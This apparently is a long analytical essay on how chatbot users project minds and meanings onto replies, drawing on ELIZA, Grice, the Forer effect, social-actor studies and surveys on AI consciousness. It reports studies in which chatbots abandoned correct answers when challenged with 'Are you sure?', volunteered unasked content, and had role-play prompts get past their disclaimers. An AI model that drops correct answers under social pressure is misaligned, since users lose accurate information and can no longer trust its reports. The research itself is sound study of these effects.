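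Eisenmann and colleagues hold that the meanings people produce with ELIZA are real social objects, not illusions. This is reasonable if it refers to what the exchange meant to the user and what the user did as a result, but it does not make a user right when she says that ELIZA understood her trouble with her father. They also write that the extra work of making sense of ELIZA left users more satisfied, as random answers had done in Garfinkel's experiment. But Garfinkel's 1959 list of findings includes no measure of satisfaction, and he had no comparison group, so he could not have shown an increase.

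### What "be honest with her" conveys

The philosopher Paul Grice described this competence more exactly in lectures in 1967. According to his cooperative principle, people in a conversation expect each other to contribute what its purpose requires at that point. Grice divided this into maxims of quantity (give enough information and no more), quality (say only what you believe and have evidence for), relation (be relevant) and manner (be clear). The principle lets people convey more than they say. If a driver says that the car is out of petrol and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner", the driver infers that the garage is probably open and sells petrol. Grice called such an unstated message a conversational implicature. The hearer works it out by asking what the speaker must think for the remark to be cooperative.

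Taken literally, the reply "I think you should be honest with her" does not say whether to tell the sister. A user who applies Grice's principle might reason as follows:

1. The adviser is trying to answer my question, so the remark about honesty must be relevant to it.
2. It is relevant if telling her is the honest course. The answer is therefore yes.
3. A plain "yes" would have been enough. The adviser chose to mention honesty, and so must suspect that I am tempted to make up an excuse.

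The second step takes little inference, since almost anyone who saw the question and the reply together would read the reply as a yes. The third assumes an adviser who considered several phrasings and chose one. But the software sampled "honest" and could have sampled "gentle" instead, in which case the user would have inferred that the adviser was worried about the sister's feelings. The scores used for sampling depend on the user's message, so the word is not purely random, but a single sample is weaker evidence of a suspicion than a friend's considered choice.

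Implicature explains how a user interprets a single remark. The documentary method works across a conversation, so the user can treat the third point as established when the next reply arrives. Through these two kinds of inference, the user adds at least four things to the eight words on the screen.

| What the reader adds | In this example | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| A speaker | Someone holds the opinion | The words "I think" |
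| A grasp of the situation | The adviser sees that the unpaid loan is the sore point | "Her", which refers to the sister |
| Reasons | An excuse would come out and hurt her more | None |
| An intention to help | The adviser wants the two of them to stay on good terms | A phrase that people use to give advice |

Reasons are the easiest of these additions to check because the user can ask for them. However, a chatbot can also produce plausible reasons after the fact.

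Readers can especially easily take general statements to be about themselves. In 1948, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and, a week later, what looked like individual profiles. Every profile contained the same thirteen statements, most of them from an astrology book, including one about having a great need for other people to like you. On average, the students rated their profile's accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5. Psychologists call this the Forer effect, or the Barnum effect after the showman P. T. Barnum.

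A chatbot might tell a user, "You care about your sister, but you also need to protect yourself." Suppose this would seem accurate to 80% of all people who ask about lending money to a sister, and to 95% of those whose situation the writer had understood. The likelihood ratio is 95 divided by 80, or about 1.2, so the remark's apparent accuracy is very weak evidence of understanding. A remark that would fit only 10% of such people, for example that the user is still angry about a loan for a car, would have a ratio of 95 divided by 10, or 9.5, if it were right and the user had not already mentioned the car. The user can feel equally understood in both cases.

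Forer told his students that the profile was theirs alone. A chatbot's reply really does depend on what the user typed, but some of its sentences may still suit nearly everyone who types something similar. A user who asked about a quarrel could check this by describing a friend's different quarrel to the chatbot and seeing which sentences reappear.

### Correcting a misunderstanding

People deal with trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding through practices that researchers call repair. Someone signals the trouble, and one of the speakers fixes it. A person who says "No, I meant the money I owe her" is correcting the listener's understanding of an earlier remark, and so assumes that the listener had understood it in some way. Repair also depends on whom people think they are addressing, according to the review *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation,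 Amplification, and Detection* (2026). The review cites conversations in which a person spoke a chatbot's words aloud and only some participants knew where the words came from.

Users have done most of the work of establishing mutual understanding with chatbots. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label turns in real conversations with OpenAI's models. Users asked for or offered clarification three times as often as the models did, and asked roughly sixteen times as many follow-up questions. In a comparison set of conversations where a person played the assistant, both sides asked for or offered clarification at similar rates.

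The models seldom asked what a user meant, and in 45% of their turns they gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. This also affects implicature. If a friend warns someone, unasked, to put a loan to their sister in writing, the friend probably thinks she may not repay it. The same warning is much weaker evidence of such doubt when it comes from a chatbot that routinely adds such warnings.

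In *Performance without understanding*, Pütz and Esposito (2024) examined what happens when a user objects. They told ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, "I dropped a violin on the bottle and it broke," and it responded as if the violin had broken. In one of several corrections, they wrote that they had meant the bottle, and the chatbot apologised for misunderstanding and gave a correct account. When they wrote instead that "the other thing broke" and there were now small pieces of glass, it apologised again but described a bottle that someone had dropped. In another conversation, the chatbot wrongly denied that 9791 is a prime number. It corrected itself when asked "Are you sure?", but returned to the wrong answer when asked whether it was sure now.

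Pütz and Esposito conclude that such a chatbot can take part in repair without understanding what is being repaired. In their view, it uses the words of the correction, and any correct result is accidental. When it apologizes for a misunderstanding, the user may therefore project onto it an adviser who now understands. But failure with one wording does not show that success with another was luck, because a system with a real but unreliable ability would also succeed with some wordings and fail with others. The evidence is a few conversations that the researchers wrote themselves, with a model now several generations old.

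A larger test by Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude*, suggests that the result depends heavily on the model. They gave five models 2,511 solvable math word problems and 2,600 unsolvable ones, and followed each reply with a scripted challenge such as "Are you sure?" GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept at least 98% of their correct answers to the solvable problems, but a DeepSeek model kept only 57%. The DeepSeek model also corrected 62 to 70% of its wrong answers, while GPT-4o mostly repeated its errors.

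The DeepSeek model initially got 95% of the solvable problems right, but asking "Are you sure?" every time would lower its score to about 57%. For GPT-4o, the question would change almost nothing. The flip that Pütz and Esposito found therefore persists in some later models and has nearly disappeared in others, at least for arithmetic. A user who takes a changed answer as a sign of reflection, or an unchanged one as a sign of confidence, may be seeing only how a particular model tends to respond. Lachenmaier and colleagues used scripted challenges on mathematical problems, and none of their five models is among the strongest of late 2026. Their findings may not apply to a user who tells a current chatbot that it has misjudged her sister.

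### Random answers and informative ones

Unlike a current chatbot, Garfinkel's counsellor gave answers that were independent of the questions. The mutual information between question and answer was zero, so knowing the question did not help predict the answer. Two students with different problems could therefore receive the same first nine answers. A chatbot's reply about the sister would make no sense to someone who had asked about a physics degree.

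ELIZA lies between the two. Its replies depended on what the user typed, so they carried information about the question. But they were mostly the user's own words put into a template, and told the user almost nothing new about families or money. A language model's reply also draws on information stored in its parameters during training. In the test by Lachenmaier and colleagues, the five models solved between 85 and 98% of the answerable problems at the first attempt. Random numbers would almost never have matched the solutions, and a reader's interpretation could not have made them correct.

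People in the yes–no demonstration found sensible advice in replies that contained none, so finding such advice in a reply is poor evidence that it was there. But the demonstration cannot show that people invent the advice they find in a chatbot's replies. Learning what a reply contributes requires comparing it with something other than the reader's impression, such as a known solution or the outcome of following the advice.

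Some problems in the same test were closer to Garfinkel's situation because they left out information needed for a solution. The models handled only 18 to 45% of these appropriately. In the other cases they usually gave a definite answer, although many of those replies also mentioned that something was missing. The question about the sister also leaves out a lot, including whether the user has savings and what happened to the last loan. A reply can take account of everything the user typed and still have no basis for a view on these points, so a user who reads such a view into the reply has supplied it.

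## Why people attribute a mind to a chatbot, and how far

In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts. They asked the students to write down what happened. As Reinecke recounts in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, only one student described the film in purely geometric terms. The others wrote about characters who fought, gave chase or wanted to escape. These viewers had less reason to infer a mind than Garfinkel's students, who believed that a person was answering them.

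Heider and Simmel choreographed the shapes in their film, and when they asked a second group to treat the shapes as people, nearly everyone called the large triangle aggressive. Viewers would have disagreed more if they had been inventing freely. A student who wrote that the triangle was angry may not have believed it, because "it chased them out" may just be the shortest way to describe the movement. These responses therefore show how readily people use the language of motives, but not what they believe.

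### A cheap mistake

Reinecke reports a theory that this comes so easily because our ancestors did better by detecting too many agents than too few. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass can run from what turns out to be the wind, or ignore what turns out to be a predator. If the second mistake is 1,000 times as harmful as the first, running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. A creature that followed this rule could do well even if nearly all its alarms were false.

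Language may set off the same response. Reinecke cites research on infants in which the ability to communicate was often a better cue to agency than physical resemblance to familiar agents. The medium adds to this. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that a user sees the same kind of chat window and messages whether the other party is a sister or a language model.

This theory explains quick reactions better than settled opinions. It could explain why a user winces at a reply that seems offended. But a user who still believes months later that the chatbot was hurt has had time to reconsider, so the theory explains little of that belief. Reinecke suggests that the tendency to humanise chatbots may be irresistible. That is plausible for the first impression, but people's ratings of ChatGPT show that many do resist the belief.

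### Politeness to a desktop computer

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules to computers, a claim known as "computers are social actors". People tend to soften their criticism when the person they are judging asks for it directly, and one experiment tested whether they are as polite to computers. Participants took a lesson from a computer, then a test, after which the computer praised its own teaching. Those who then rated its performance on the same machine did so more favorably than those who used a different machine or paper.

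Nass and Youngme Moon explained such results in 2000 as mindlessness, a term they took from the psychologist Ellen Langer. Certain cues, such as output in words, interactivity and a job that people usually do, trigger a familiar social script, which the person follows without considering whether it fits. A mistaken belief about what a computer is cannot explain the results, because the participants agreed that computers are not people and that nobody should treat them as people.

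If people's social response to computers really is mindless, distraction should leave it intact and weaken only their second thoughts. Eun-Ju Lee reported something like this in 2010. Her participants liked a computer that flattered them more than one that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of what it told them and more likely to reject its answers. The suspicion disappeared when she gave them a second task to do at the same time, which suggests that doubting the flattering computer took more attention than liking it.

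Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment and reported in 2023 that people did not treat a desktop computer as a social actor. She suggested that the theory may hold only for emerging technology, to which people have not yet adapted. Her explanation would leave room for social responses to chatbots, but we cannot tell from a failed replication whether people have changed since the 1990s or the original effect was weaker than it looked. Testing her explanation would mean following users of one new technology for years to see whether their politeness fades.

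Either way, her result counts against the strongest version of the claim, that words on a screen and a human job are enough, because desktop computers still have both.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

Mindlessness does not explain why one user thanks a chatbot and another treats it like a search box. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed three factors in *On Seeing Human* (2007), each with a testable prediction.

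The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind. People know firsthand only what it is like to be human, so they reason about unfamiliar things from the human case until they learn something better. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming surveyed Americans about ChatGPT and found that the people who used it most were also the most likely to attribute consciousness to it, Colombatto told Imprint for *Tool or conscious entity?*. They had expected experience with chatbots to reduce the tendency, as the theory seems to imply. Colombatto added that the direction of cause is unknown, since people who sense a mind in ChatGPT may use it more. The finding is also weaker evidence against the theory than it first appears, because daily use gives people more human-like conversation but teaches them almost nothing about how a chatbot works.

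The second factor is the wish to predict and control one's surroundings. Waytz and colleagues found in 2010 that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say that the machines seemed to have minds of their own, and that people attributed more human qualities to an agent when they had a reason to predict its behaviour. In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* applies similar reasoning to chatbots and calls it a coping strategy to treat an opaque system as a person. Chatbots can be hard to predict because sampling can produce different answers to the same question, such as "be honest with her" on Monday and "be gentle with her" on Tuesday. A user who knows nothing about sampling may conclude that the chatbot's mood has changed.

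The third factor is the wish for company. In 2008, Epley and colleagues reported that lonelier people attributed more human qualities to gadgets, although the sample was small. Jennifer Bartz and colleagues repeated the study in 2016 with a larger sample. Loneliness was again associated with anthropomorphism, but anxiety about close relationships predicted it better, and reminding people of someone close to them made them anthropomorphize less. This factor resembles what Maeda and Quan-Haase call projective desire, but here the desire is one cause among several.

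Most of the evidence for the three factors comes from gadgets, pets and robots that could not hold a conversation. The factors are also almost entirely about the perceiver, so they can help explain why two people judge the same chatbot differently, but they do little to explain why both attribute more of a mind to it than to a toaster.

### One chatbot, three descriptions

Researchers can measure how much the reader contributes more directly by keeping the system the same and changing what people believe about it. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 310 people talk to a chatbot for mental health support. Before the conversation, the researchers told some participants that the chatbot had caring motives, others that it had manipulative ones, and a third group that it had none.

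Of the participants told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed it afterward. The neutral description was believed by 79% of those who received it, but only 44% of those warned that the chatbot was manipulative believed the warning. Participants who thought the chatbot had a caring motive also rated it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job.

A sentence or two of introduction could therefore change how people saw the same system, which is good evidence that they projected part of what they saw. But the introduction did not fully determine their view. Only 44% of those told that the chatbot was manipulative came to think so, perhaps because its replies seemed kind or because the others already viewed chatbots favourably.

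The comparison between perceived motives and ratings is less reliable than the comparison between the groups. The researchers assigned the descriptions at random, but participants formed their own opinions about the motives, and enjoying the conversation might have led someone both to believe the motive was caring and to give high ratings.

Participants who used the same system also did not all get the same text. A person who expects care may write more warmly and get a warmer reply. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found signs of a feedback loop in which the conversation reinforced the user's initial picture of the system. Half of the participants talked to a system based on GPT-3 and the rest to a rule-based program like ELIZA, and the descriptions had more effect with GPT-3. Stark's puzzle about animation was that fluent text should leave an audience less to project. This result suggests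 one answer, that a model can reinforce the user's expectations by adapting its replies, which ELIZA's fixed templates cannot do.

Later experiments also found that the way an AI is described affects how much mind people attribute to it. In one, 470 people watched short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and those who saw the companion video credited the models with a broader range of mental capacities. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,702 participants read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient increased the mind people perceived in it, including its capacity for both thought and emotion, more than calling it autonomous did, and also increased their moral concern for it. Autonomy had the larger effect on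 how threatening it seemed. However, participants who are told that an AI is sentient and then credit it with emotions may just be accepting the premise, so these four experiments show more about how people connect such ideas than about what they would conclude unprompted.

*We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) proposes checking, in work of this kind, whether anything in the system changed when the attribution changed. Nothing in the model changed between the caring and manipulative introductions.

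### The same message from a person or a machine

Experiments with labels keep the text the same and vary its stated source. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) had people describe a difficult situation, then gave them a reply written by either a person or a chatbot. The researchers independently varied whether they said the reply came from a person or a chatbot. Replies written by the chatbot made people feel more heard than replies written by people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

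Matan Rubin and colleagues found the same penalty in nine studies with 6,282 participants, published in 2025. Language models wrote all the replies, but participants rated them as more empathic and supportive when told that a person had written them. This held when the researchers changed the length of the replies, the delay before they arrived and the model that wrote them. Participants who suspected that the supposed human writer had used AI also found less empathy in the reply.

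Since the words were identical, the difference must have come from the reader. A message such as "That sounds exhausting, and I'm sorry you're facing it alone" seems more empathetic when the reader thinks a person took the trouble to write it. In Rubin's studies, the penalty applied mainly to replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense if people think a machine can understand a situation but cannot feel sorry about it.

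These findings count against the idea that fluent text makes readers forget its source. Chatbot users are nearly always in the AI-label condition, since they have opened a product labelled as AI. Knowing the source evidently reduces what they find in the text, but people still felt heard by replies they knew were artificial. Yin's results suggest that much of this effect came from the quality of the replies.

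### Acting, speaking and believing

People can do three different things that look like attributing a mind to a chatbot. They can behave socially towards it, by thanking it or apologising for a long question. They can describe it with mental words, as in "it thinks I should tell her". Or they can believe that it has experiences, meaning that there is something it feels like to be the chatbot.

People often behave socially towards machines without believing that they have minds. Nass's participants were polite to what they knew was a machine. In a survey described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social interactions with language models. A third of those users, or about 9% of all the adults, considered their chatbot a friend, which may mean only that they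 found it good to talk to.

The words people use are even weaker evidence that they believe a chatbot has a mind. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, observes that people say such systems know, decide and want things even though they know the systems have no inner life. People also say a thermostat thinks the room is cold. Thellman et al. (2026) distinguish between attributing a mental state and believing that the state corresponds to something real in the agent. The distinction applies to fictional characters too, since readers of *Hamlet* argue about what the prince wants without believing he exists.

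Belief is hardest to measure because researchers usually have only people's statements to go on. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically investigated which mental states lie behind these statements. A person who ticks "conscious" on a form may firmly believe it, may be reporting an impression they don't trust, or may be using the word to praise the product. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, separate attributions of experience from attributions of intelligence, such as the ability to reason and plan, but a remark like "It understood my problem" could express either.

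Users can make projective inferences without believing that a chatbot has experiences. A user who is sure that the chatbot feels nothing can still read suspicion into the advice "be honest with her."

### Ratings from rocks to people

When asked to rate AI on a numerical scale, most people place it near the bottom for feeling and somewhat higher for planning. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) recruited 975 Americans to rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, including a rock, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description of each. They rated each entity from 0 to 100 on agency (planning and self-control), experience (pain and pleasure), moral agency (responsibility for doing harm) and moral patiency (deserving protection from harm).

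| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Adult human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 22 (Jennie, a robot puppy) | 39 (Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy) | 94 |
| Experience | 5 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) | 17 (Jennie) | 97 |
| Moral agency | 23 (Roomba) | 55 (Tesla's self-driving car) | 94 |
| Moral patiency | 18 (Roomba) | 36 (Jennie) | 95 |

The ratings for ChatGPT's capacity for pain and pleasure did not differ significantly from those for a rock. ChatGPT scored no higher for agency than Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, or Wysa, a mental health chatbot. Replika scored slightly higher than ChatGPT for experience, and the robot puppy higher still, so an emotional purpose or a lifelike body can raise the rating a little. All the AIs still scored well below an ant for experience.

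The moral ratings follow a different pattern. People rated ChatGPT about as responsible for harm as a cat, and the self-driving car about as responsible as a chimpanzee. Someone can therefore think a system has done wrong while thinking it feels nothing.

A picture and two sentences convey much less than a conversation does. Ladak and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing just three prompts with its replies. The low ratings measure what people think of ChatGPT in general, and a user in the middle of a long conversation about a sister may well respond differently.

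Louis Longin of LMU Munich and colleagues (2026) compared how people judge humans and machines that behave the same way. According to Exame's *IA pode agir como gente* (2026), the study had 1,092 British participants in five experiments. Some read about a person who reacted more or less strongly to sounds or to other people's emotions, and others read the same scenario with an artificial agent. They then rated how conscious or how aware the character was of its surroundings. Stronger reactions raised every rating, but SciTechDaily reports that participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. The ratings were much closer when the question used the word "aware", although Exame notes that humans were still rated higher at the highest levels of responsiveness.

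Longin and colleagues see this as essentialism, in which people judge consciousness by what a thing is and awareness by what it does. That may be right, but different prior odds could produce a similar pattern without prejudice. Someone who is 99% sure that a person is conscious, and then sees that person barely react, is still 98% sure if the likelihood ratio is 0.5. Impressive behaviour from a machine might raise a 2% estimate only to 9%, as in the earlier calculation about care. Participants rated degrees, not probabilities, so this is an analogy, but it shows how people can reasonably reach different verdicts about identical behaviour.

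Even the meaning of "aware" is unstable. The preprint *Folk attribution of awareness to artificial systems* describes four similarly designed studies with 719 participants. Ratings of awareness rose with responsive behaviour for both humans and machines. But when the researchers asked about awareness and consciousness together, participants rated highly responsive machines as less aware than equally responsive humans. Asking about consciousness seems to have changed how participants understood "aware", perhaps by making them take it to imply an inner life. When a survey asks only one of these questions, participants have no help in deciding which sense is meant.

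### Where "one in three" comes from

Roughly one in three chatbot users has thought their chatbot might be conscious, according to the philosophers Julian Koplin and Megan Frances Moss. They gave the figure in an article, republished by ScienceAlert, responding to what Richard Dawkins wrote in May 2026 about his conversations with Claude. In the copy on Rationale, the figure links to a blog post by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which gathers public opinion on AI.

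That post, CIP's *People are starting to believe that AI is conscious*, reports that 36.3% of people had felt that an AI "truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious". A second post, by CIP's research director Zarinah Agnew, gives the number of respondents as 1,023 and uses the heading "One third of people have considered that AI might be conscious". As the finding spread, the experience of feeling understood by an AI or of finding it seemingly conscious was reported as a thought about consciousness, and a sample that CIP calls the global public was reported as chatbot users.

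The first change matters more. A user who found a reply about her sister perceptive could truthfully say yes without ever wondering whether the chatbot was conscious. CIP asked what had given people the impression, and many of the answers concern usefulness. Forty-five participants agreed with the answer that the AI gave the feedback they expected, and 38 with one about selecting the tasks they needed. Others agreed that it had slowly changed its tone, or mentioned that it had said it understood human feelings. Asking two separate questions would fix the problem. A larger sample would not, because random sampling error with 1,023 respondents would be only about three percentage points either way.

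Other surveys produce quite different figures. Colombatto and Fleming questioned a stratified sample of 300 Americans, according to the University of Waterloo, and Reinecke reports that 67% attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. In the AIMS survey, whose results Ladak and colleagues report, the Sentience Institute asked a nationally representative sample of Americans about sentience, which it defined as the capacity for positive and negative experiences.

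| Survey | What a respondent had to report | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | ChatGPT has at least some degree of conscious experience | 67% |
| CIP | An AI has truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious | 36% |
| AIMS | At least some existing AI is sentient | 20% |
| AIMS | ChatGPT is sentient | 10% |

The samples and dates differ, but the wording alone could explain much of the range. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that ChatGPT has experiences, but won't rule it out, counts toward the 67% but not the 10%. Colombatto overstated the result when she said in the university's announcement that AI consciousness is "already a reality" for most of the public. For belief in the ordinary sense, 10 to 20% is the better estimate, though it dates from when chatbots were much weaker. CIP says the rate of perceived consciousness is rising.

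Averages also hide large differences between regions. When CIP asked people whether AI is a well-oiled machine without consciousness, 93 to 100% agreed in Arabic-speaking regions, compared with 19 to 22% in southern Europe. If the chatbots were broadly the same, most of that gap must come from the people who answered, from what "consciousness" means in their languages and religions, or from how CIP recruited them.

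CIP also asked what would persuade people. Over half named spontaneous questions that suggest curiosity, or learning over time, and only 36.5% named statements of empathy. But people may be poor judges of what persuades them. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* cites an experiment by Kang and colleagues in which a system's self-reflection and expressions of its own emotions significantly increased perceived consciousness. The two findings do not strictly conflict, because expressing an emotion is different from expressing empathy, but a language model can easily produce both kinds of text.

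### Richard Dawkins and Claude

Dawkins, an evolutionary biologist, has spent much of his career explaining how things can look designed without a designer. In *If a machine can make jokes and write poetry* (2026), he describes nearly two days of conversation with Claude, which he named Claudia. It wrote sonnets on the Forth Bridge in several styles and discussed his unfinished novel so perceptively that he told it, "You may not know you are conscious, but you bloody well are!" He reports that he forgets such systems are machines, worries about trying their patience, and keeps any doubts about Claudia's consciousness to himself "for fear of hurting her feelings".

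All three kinds of attribution appear here, but they are inconsistent. His behaviour and language are those of a friend, as when he writes that Claudia "was pleased" with her name. His stated belief wavers. He tells the chatbot that it is conscious, then considers what would follow "if Claudia really is unconscious". He reasons that a zombie, a being that behaves competently but experiences nothing, could then survive very well, and biologists would have to explain why evolution produced consciousness at all. Consciousness might be a by-product. Pain might have to hurt so that an animal cannot overrule it. Or there might be both a conscious and an unconscious way of being competent, which would leave open whether Claude is conscious.

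Haggstrom's *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay* defends Dawkins, arguing that he hedged his claims reasonably and that his more confident critics had no better evidence. Haggstrom concedes one of their objections, that Dawkins treats Turing's test of whether machines can think as a test of consciousness. This is the main weakness of Dawkins' essay. The sonnets and the remarks on the novel are strong evidence of ability but, like a trained chatbot's warm replies, do little to show whether their author is conscious.

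His expertise may also have been the wrong kind. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, objects that he was writing outside his field and had not engaged adequately with anyone in the field he was writing about. But technical experience did not stop Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whose job included testing the company's model LaMDA, from concluding in 2022 that it was sentient. People with the same expertise can also disagree. Jerry Coyne, another evolutionary biologist, discussed the same essay on his site, Why Evolution Is True, and decided that machines are not conscious. One of his reasons is that they lack subjective sensations, which assumes the point in dispute. In these cases, what people already thought about machines seems to have influenced their conclusions more than what they knew about biology or software.

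An exchange quoted in the blog post *Oh god…Dawkins said what now?* shows how hard it can be to separate what the reader adds from what the text contains. Dawkins told the chatbot, Claudia, that he was back because of restless legs syndrome, and it replied, "I am glad." When he asked why, it explained that it had been glad because he had returned, and that this was a revealing slip that did it no credit. Dawkins took this to suggest that Claudia valued his friendship and missed him, then remembered that on his own view she did not exist between conversations. He called the explanation the most human thing she had said. He did not need to invent much, because the text already contained a slip, a motive and an embarrassed confession. Anyone reading it as fiction would have found the same lonely character, but Dawkins also considered that the confession might be true.

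## What the system itself enacts

Claudia's confession was in the transcript regardless of who read it, so in Maeda's terms it was enacted. Dawkins may have projected the further meaning he found in it.

### Telling the two apart

The two-part test sketched earlier varies either the readers or the system and keeps the other fixed. Differences in how readers interpret the same output count as projected, while differences that appear when only the system changes count as enacted.

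Suppose two groups of people rate, from 0 to 10, how much an adviser seems to care about the user with the sister. One group expects chatbots to be caring and the other doesn't. Both groups see a sympathetic reply ("That sounds hard. I think you should be honest with her") and a blunt one ("Tell her no"). The average ratings below are invented.

| Readers | Sympathetic reply | Blunt reply | Difference due to wording |
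|---|---|---|---|
| Expect care | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Do not expect care | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Difference due to expectation | 3 | 1 | |

The bottom row measures what readers project, and the last column measures the effect of what the system enacts. There is a statistical interaction between the two. Sympathetic wording adds four points among people who expect care but only two among the others, so the extra two points depend on both the reply and the reader.

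Personality can work the same way. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* compared two versions of GPT-4.1 for each participant. One wrote in a style that matched the participant's own scores on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), and the other in a style that matched the opposite scores. People felt more affiliation with the chatbot that resembled them. An introvert and an extrovert could therefore disagree about which of two chatbots is better company, and both would be responding to how the chatbots write.

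Another experiment, with 2,165 Americans, varied only the system, which referred to itself as either "I" or "the system", with or without a synthetic voice. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* reanalyses data from 1,485 of these participants to compare generations. In the original analysis, Michelle Cohn and colleagues reported in 2024 that the voice led people to anthropomorphise the system more. The voice is therefore an enacted feature with a measurable effect. But adding a voice gives a system no new understanding, so this kind of test can show that a system has a cue without showing that it has the qualities people infer from that cue.

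Varying the readers has a different weakness because it cannot reveal a projection they all share. When Heider and Simmel asked viewers to treat the shapes in their film as people, nearly everyone called the large triangle aggressive. Comparing those viewers would have revealed almost no projection. In the same way, if every user takes the word "I" to imply a speaker, that shared inference will look like a fact about the system.

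### When the reader changes the text

Both tests need text that stays the same, but in a conversation the user's messages affect the replies. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) varied whether participants believed their partner was a person or an AI. Those who believed it was an AI felt less close to it, and PsyPost reports that they also wrote shorter responses and engaged less. With a live chatbot, those shorter messages could well lead to cooler replies, a feedback loop like the one Pataranutaporn and colleagues saw signs of.

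A user can also change the output more directly by giving the chatbot a part to play. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers put ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok on the therapist's couch*, describes a study in which researchers treated the three chatbots as therapy clients. The chatbots' responses described their training as a chaotic childhood, their safety training as punishment by parents, and red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) as betrayal.

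These stories are enacted, since every reader of the transcripts would find them there. But the researchers had given the chatbots the role of therapy client, and people in therapy usually have something painful to report. The chatbots' own contribution was to take on the role readily and work details of their training into it.

Replaying conversations can help separate what users project from what the chatbot enacts. An experimenter could show a saved conversation to new readers, whose expectations can no longer affect the replies. Any differences between their interpretations would then be projection. The experimenter could also compare conversations started by people with different expectations to measure how far each person's framing had changed what the chatbot wrote.

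### What two catalogues found

In *Walkthrough of Anthropomorphic Features in AI Assistant Tools*, Maeda (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot with about 100 prompts, each in a fresh window so that earlier exchanges could not affect the reply. Some prompts were interview-style questions, such as whether the chatbot had free will. Others set everyday tasks, first plainly and then with an added role (such as best friend) or emotional cue. Maeda looked for language that implied thinking, agency, feelings or a social relationship.

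All four chatbots called themselves "I" and ended their replies by inviting the user to continue. All denied having emotions but said they were "confident" when asked "Are you sure?" Copilot wrote that it had no feelings but found its role "quite fulfilling". When a user who lacked motivation added that they were tired and wanted comfort, the replies became more sympathetic. Asking to brainstorm a character "like how friends talk to each other" changed the reply from an orderly list of questions to a chat with phrases such as "Ooh, I've got an idea". The question "What is your purpose?" also drew more human-like answers than "What is the purpose of ChatGPT?"

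Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Maeda asked in one interview question what the chatbot meant by "I feel fulfilled", so Copilot may have picked up "fulfilled" from the question. The tired user had asked for comfort, and the chatbots complied. "Confident" may only mean that an answer is likely to be right. Maeda also gives examples rather than rates, and the study had no participants to say how they perceived the replies.

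Maeda concludes from the contradictions that language models do not understand or process information in any meaningful sense. A simpler explanation is that the chatbots learned during post-training to deny having feelings, while their everyday vocabulary comes from people, who write "happy to help" without meaning that they feel happy.

*Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 random ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a public collection of a million chats, and another 1,000 that contained words such as "I", "my" and "you". It also examined how several older OpenAI models responded to 100 prompts. Two researchers coded the replies and found 17 human-like behaviours, which the team sorted into five groups: simulated inner experience, social framing, autonomy, identity and emotion. Role-play prompts were especially effective at getting past the standard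 disclaimers. Technical questions mostly produced statements of limits, while emotional ones produced expressions of empathy.

The researchers describe their coding as generous. For example, they counted "I see", at the start of a technical answer about a blocked website, as a reference to a body. They also call human-like language pervasive, but half of the real replies were in the sample because they contained pronouns. The catalogue is therefore better evidence of what kinds of behaviour occur than of how often.

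Claims of experience need particular care because some are requested fiction. One model wrote "I cry, I wallow, I break down" when asked for a brutally honest diary entry. Copilot's remark about its fulfilling role, by contrast, referred to Copilot itself.

### Where the features come from

The table below lists the likely sources of the main features. Neither catalogue covers how the models were trained, so the last column is inferred from how developers build chatbots.

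| Feature | Example | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | "As an AI language model, I cannot…" | Human writing in pretraining supplies "I", and post-training attaches it to an AI assistant |
| Sympathy | "I'm sorry to hear that" | The phrase comes from pretraining, and post-training makes it more common |
| Claimed experience | "quite fulfilling" | Pretraining, with denials added in post-training |
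| Questions back | "So what do you think?" | Post-training, and sometimes the system prompt |
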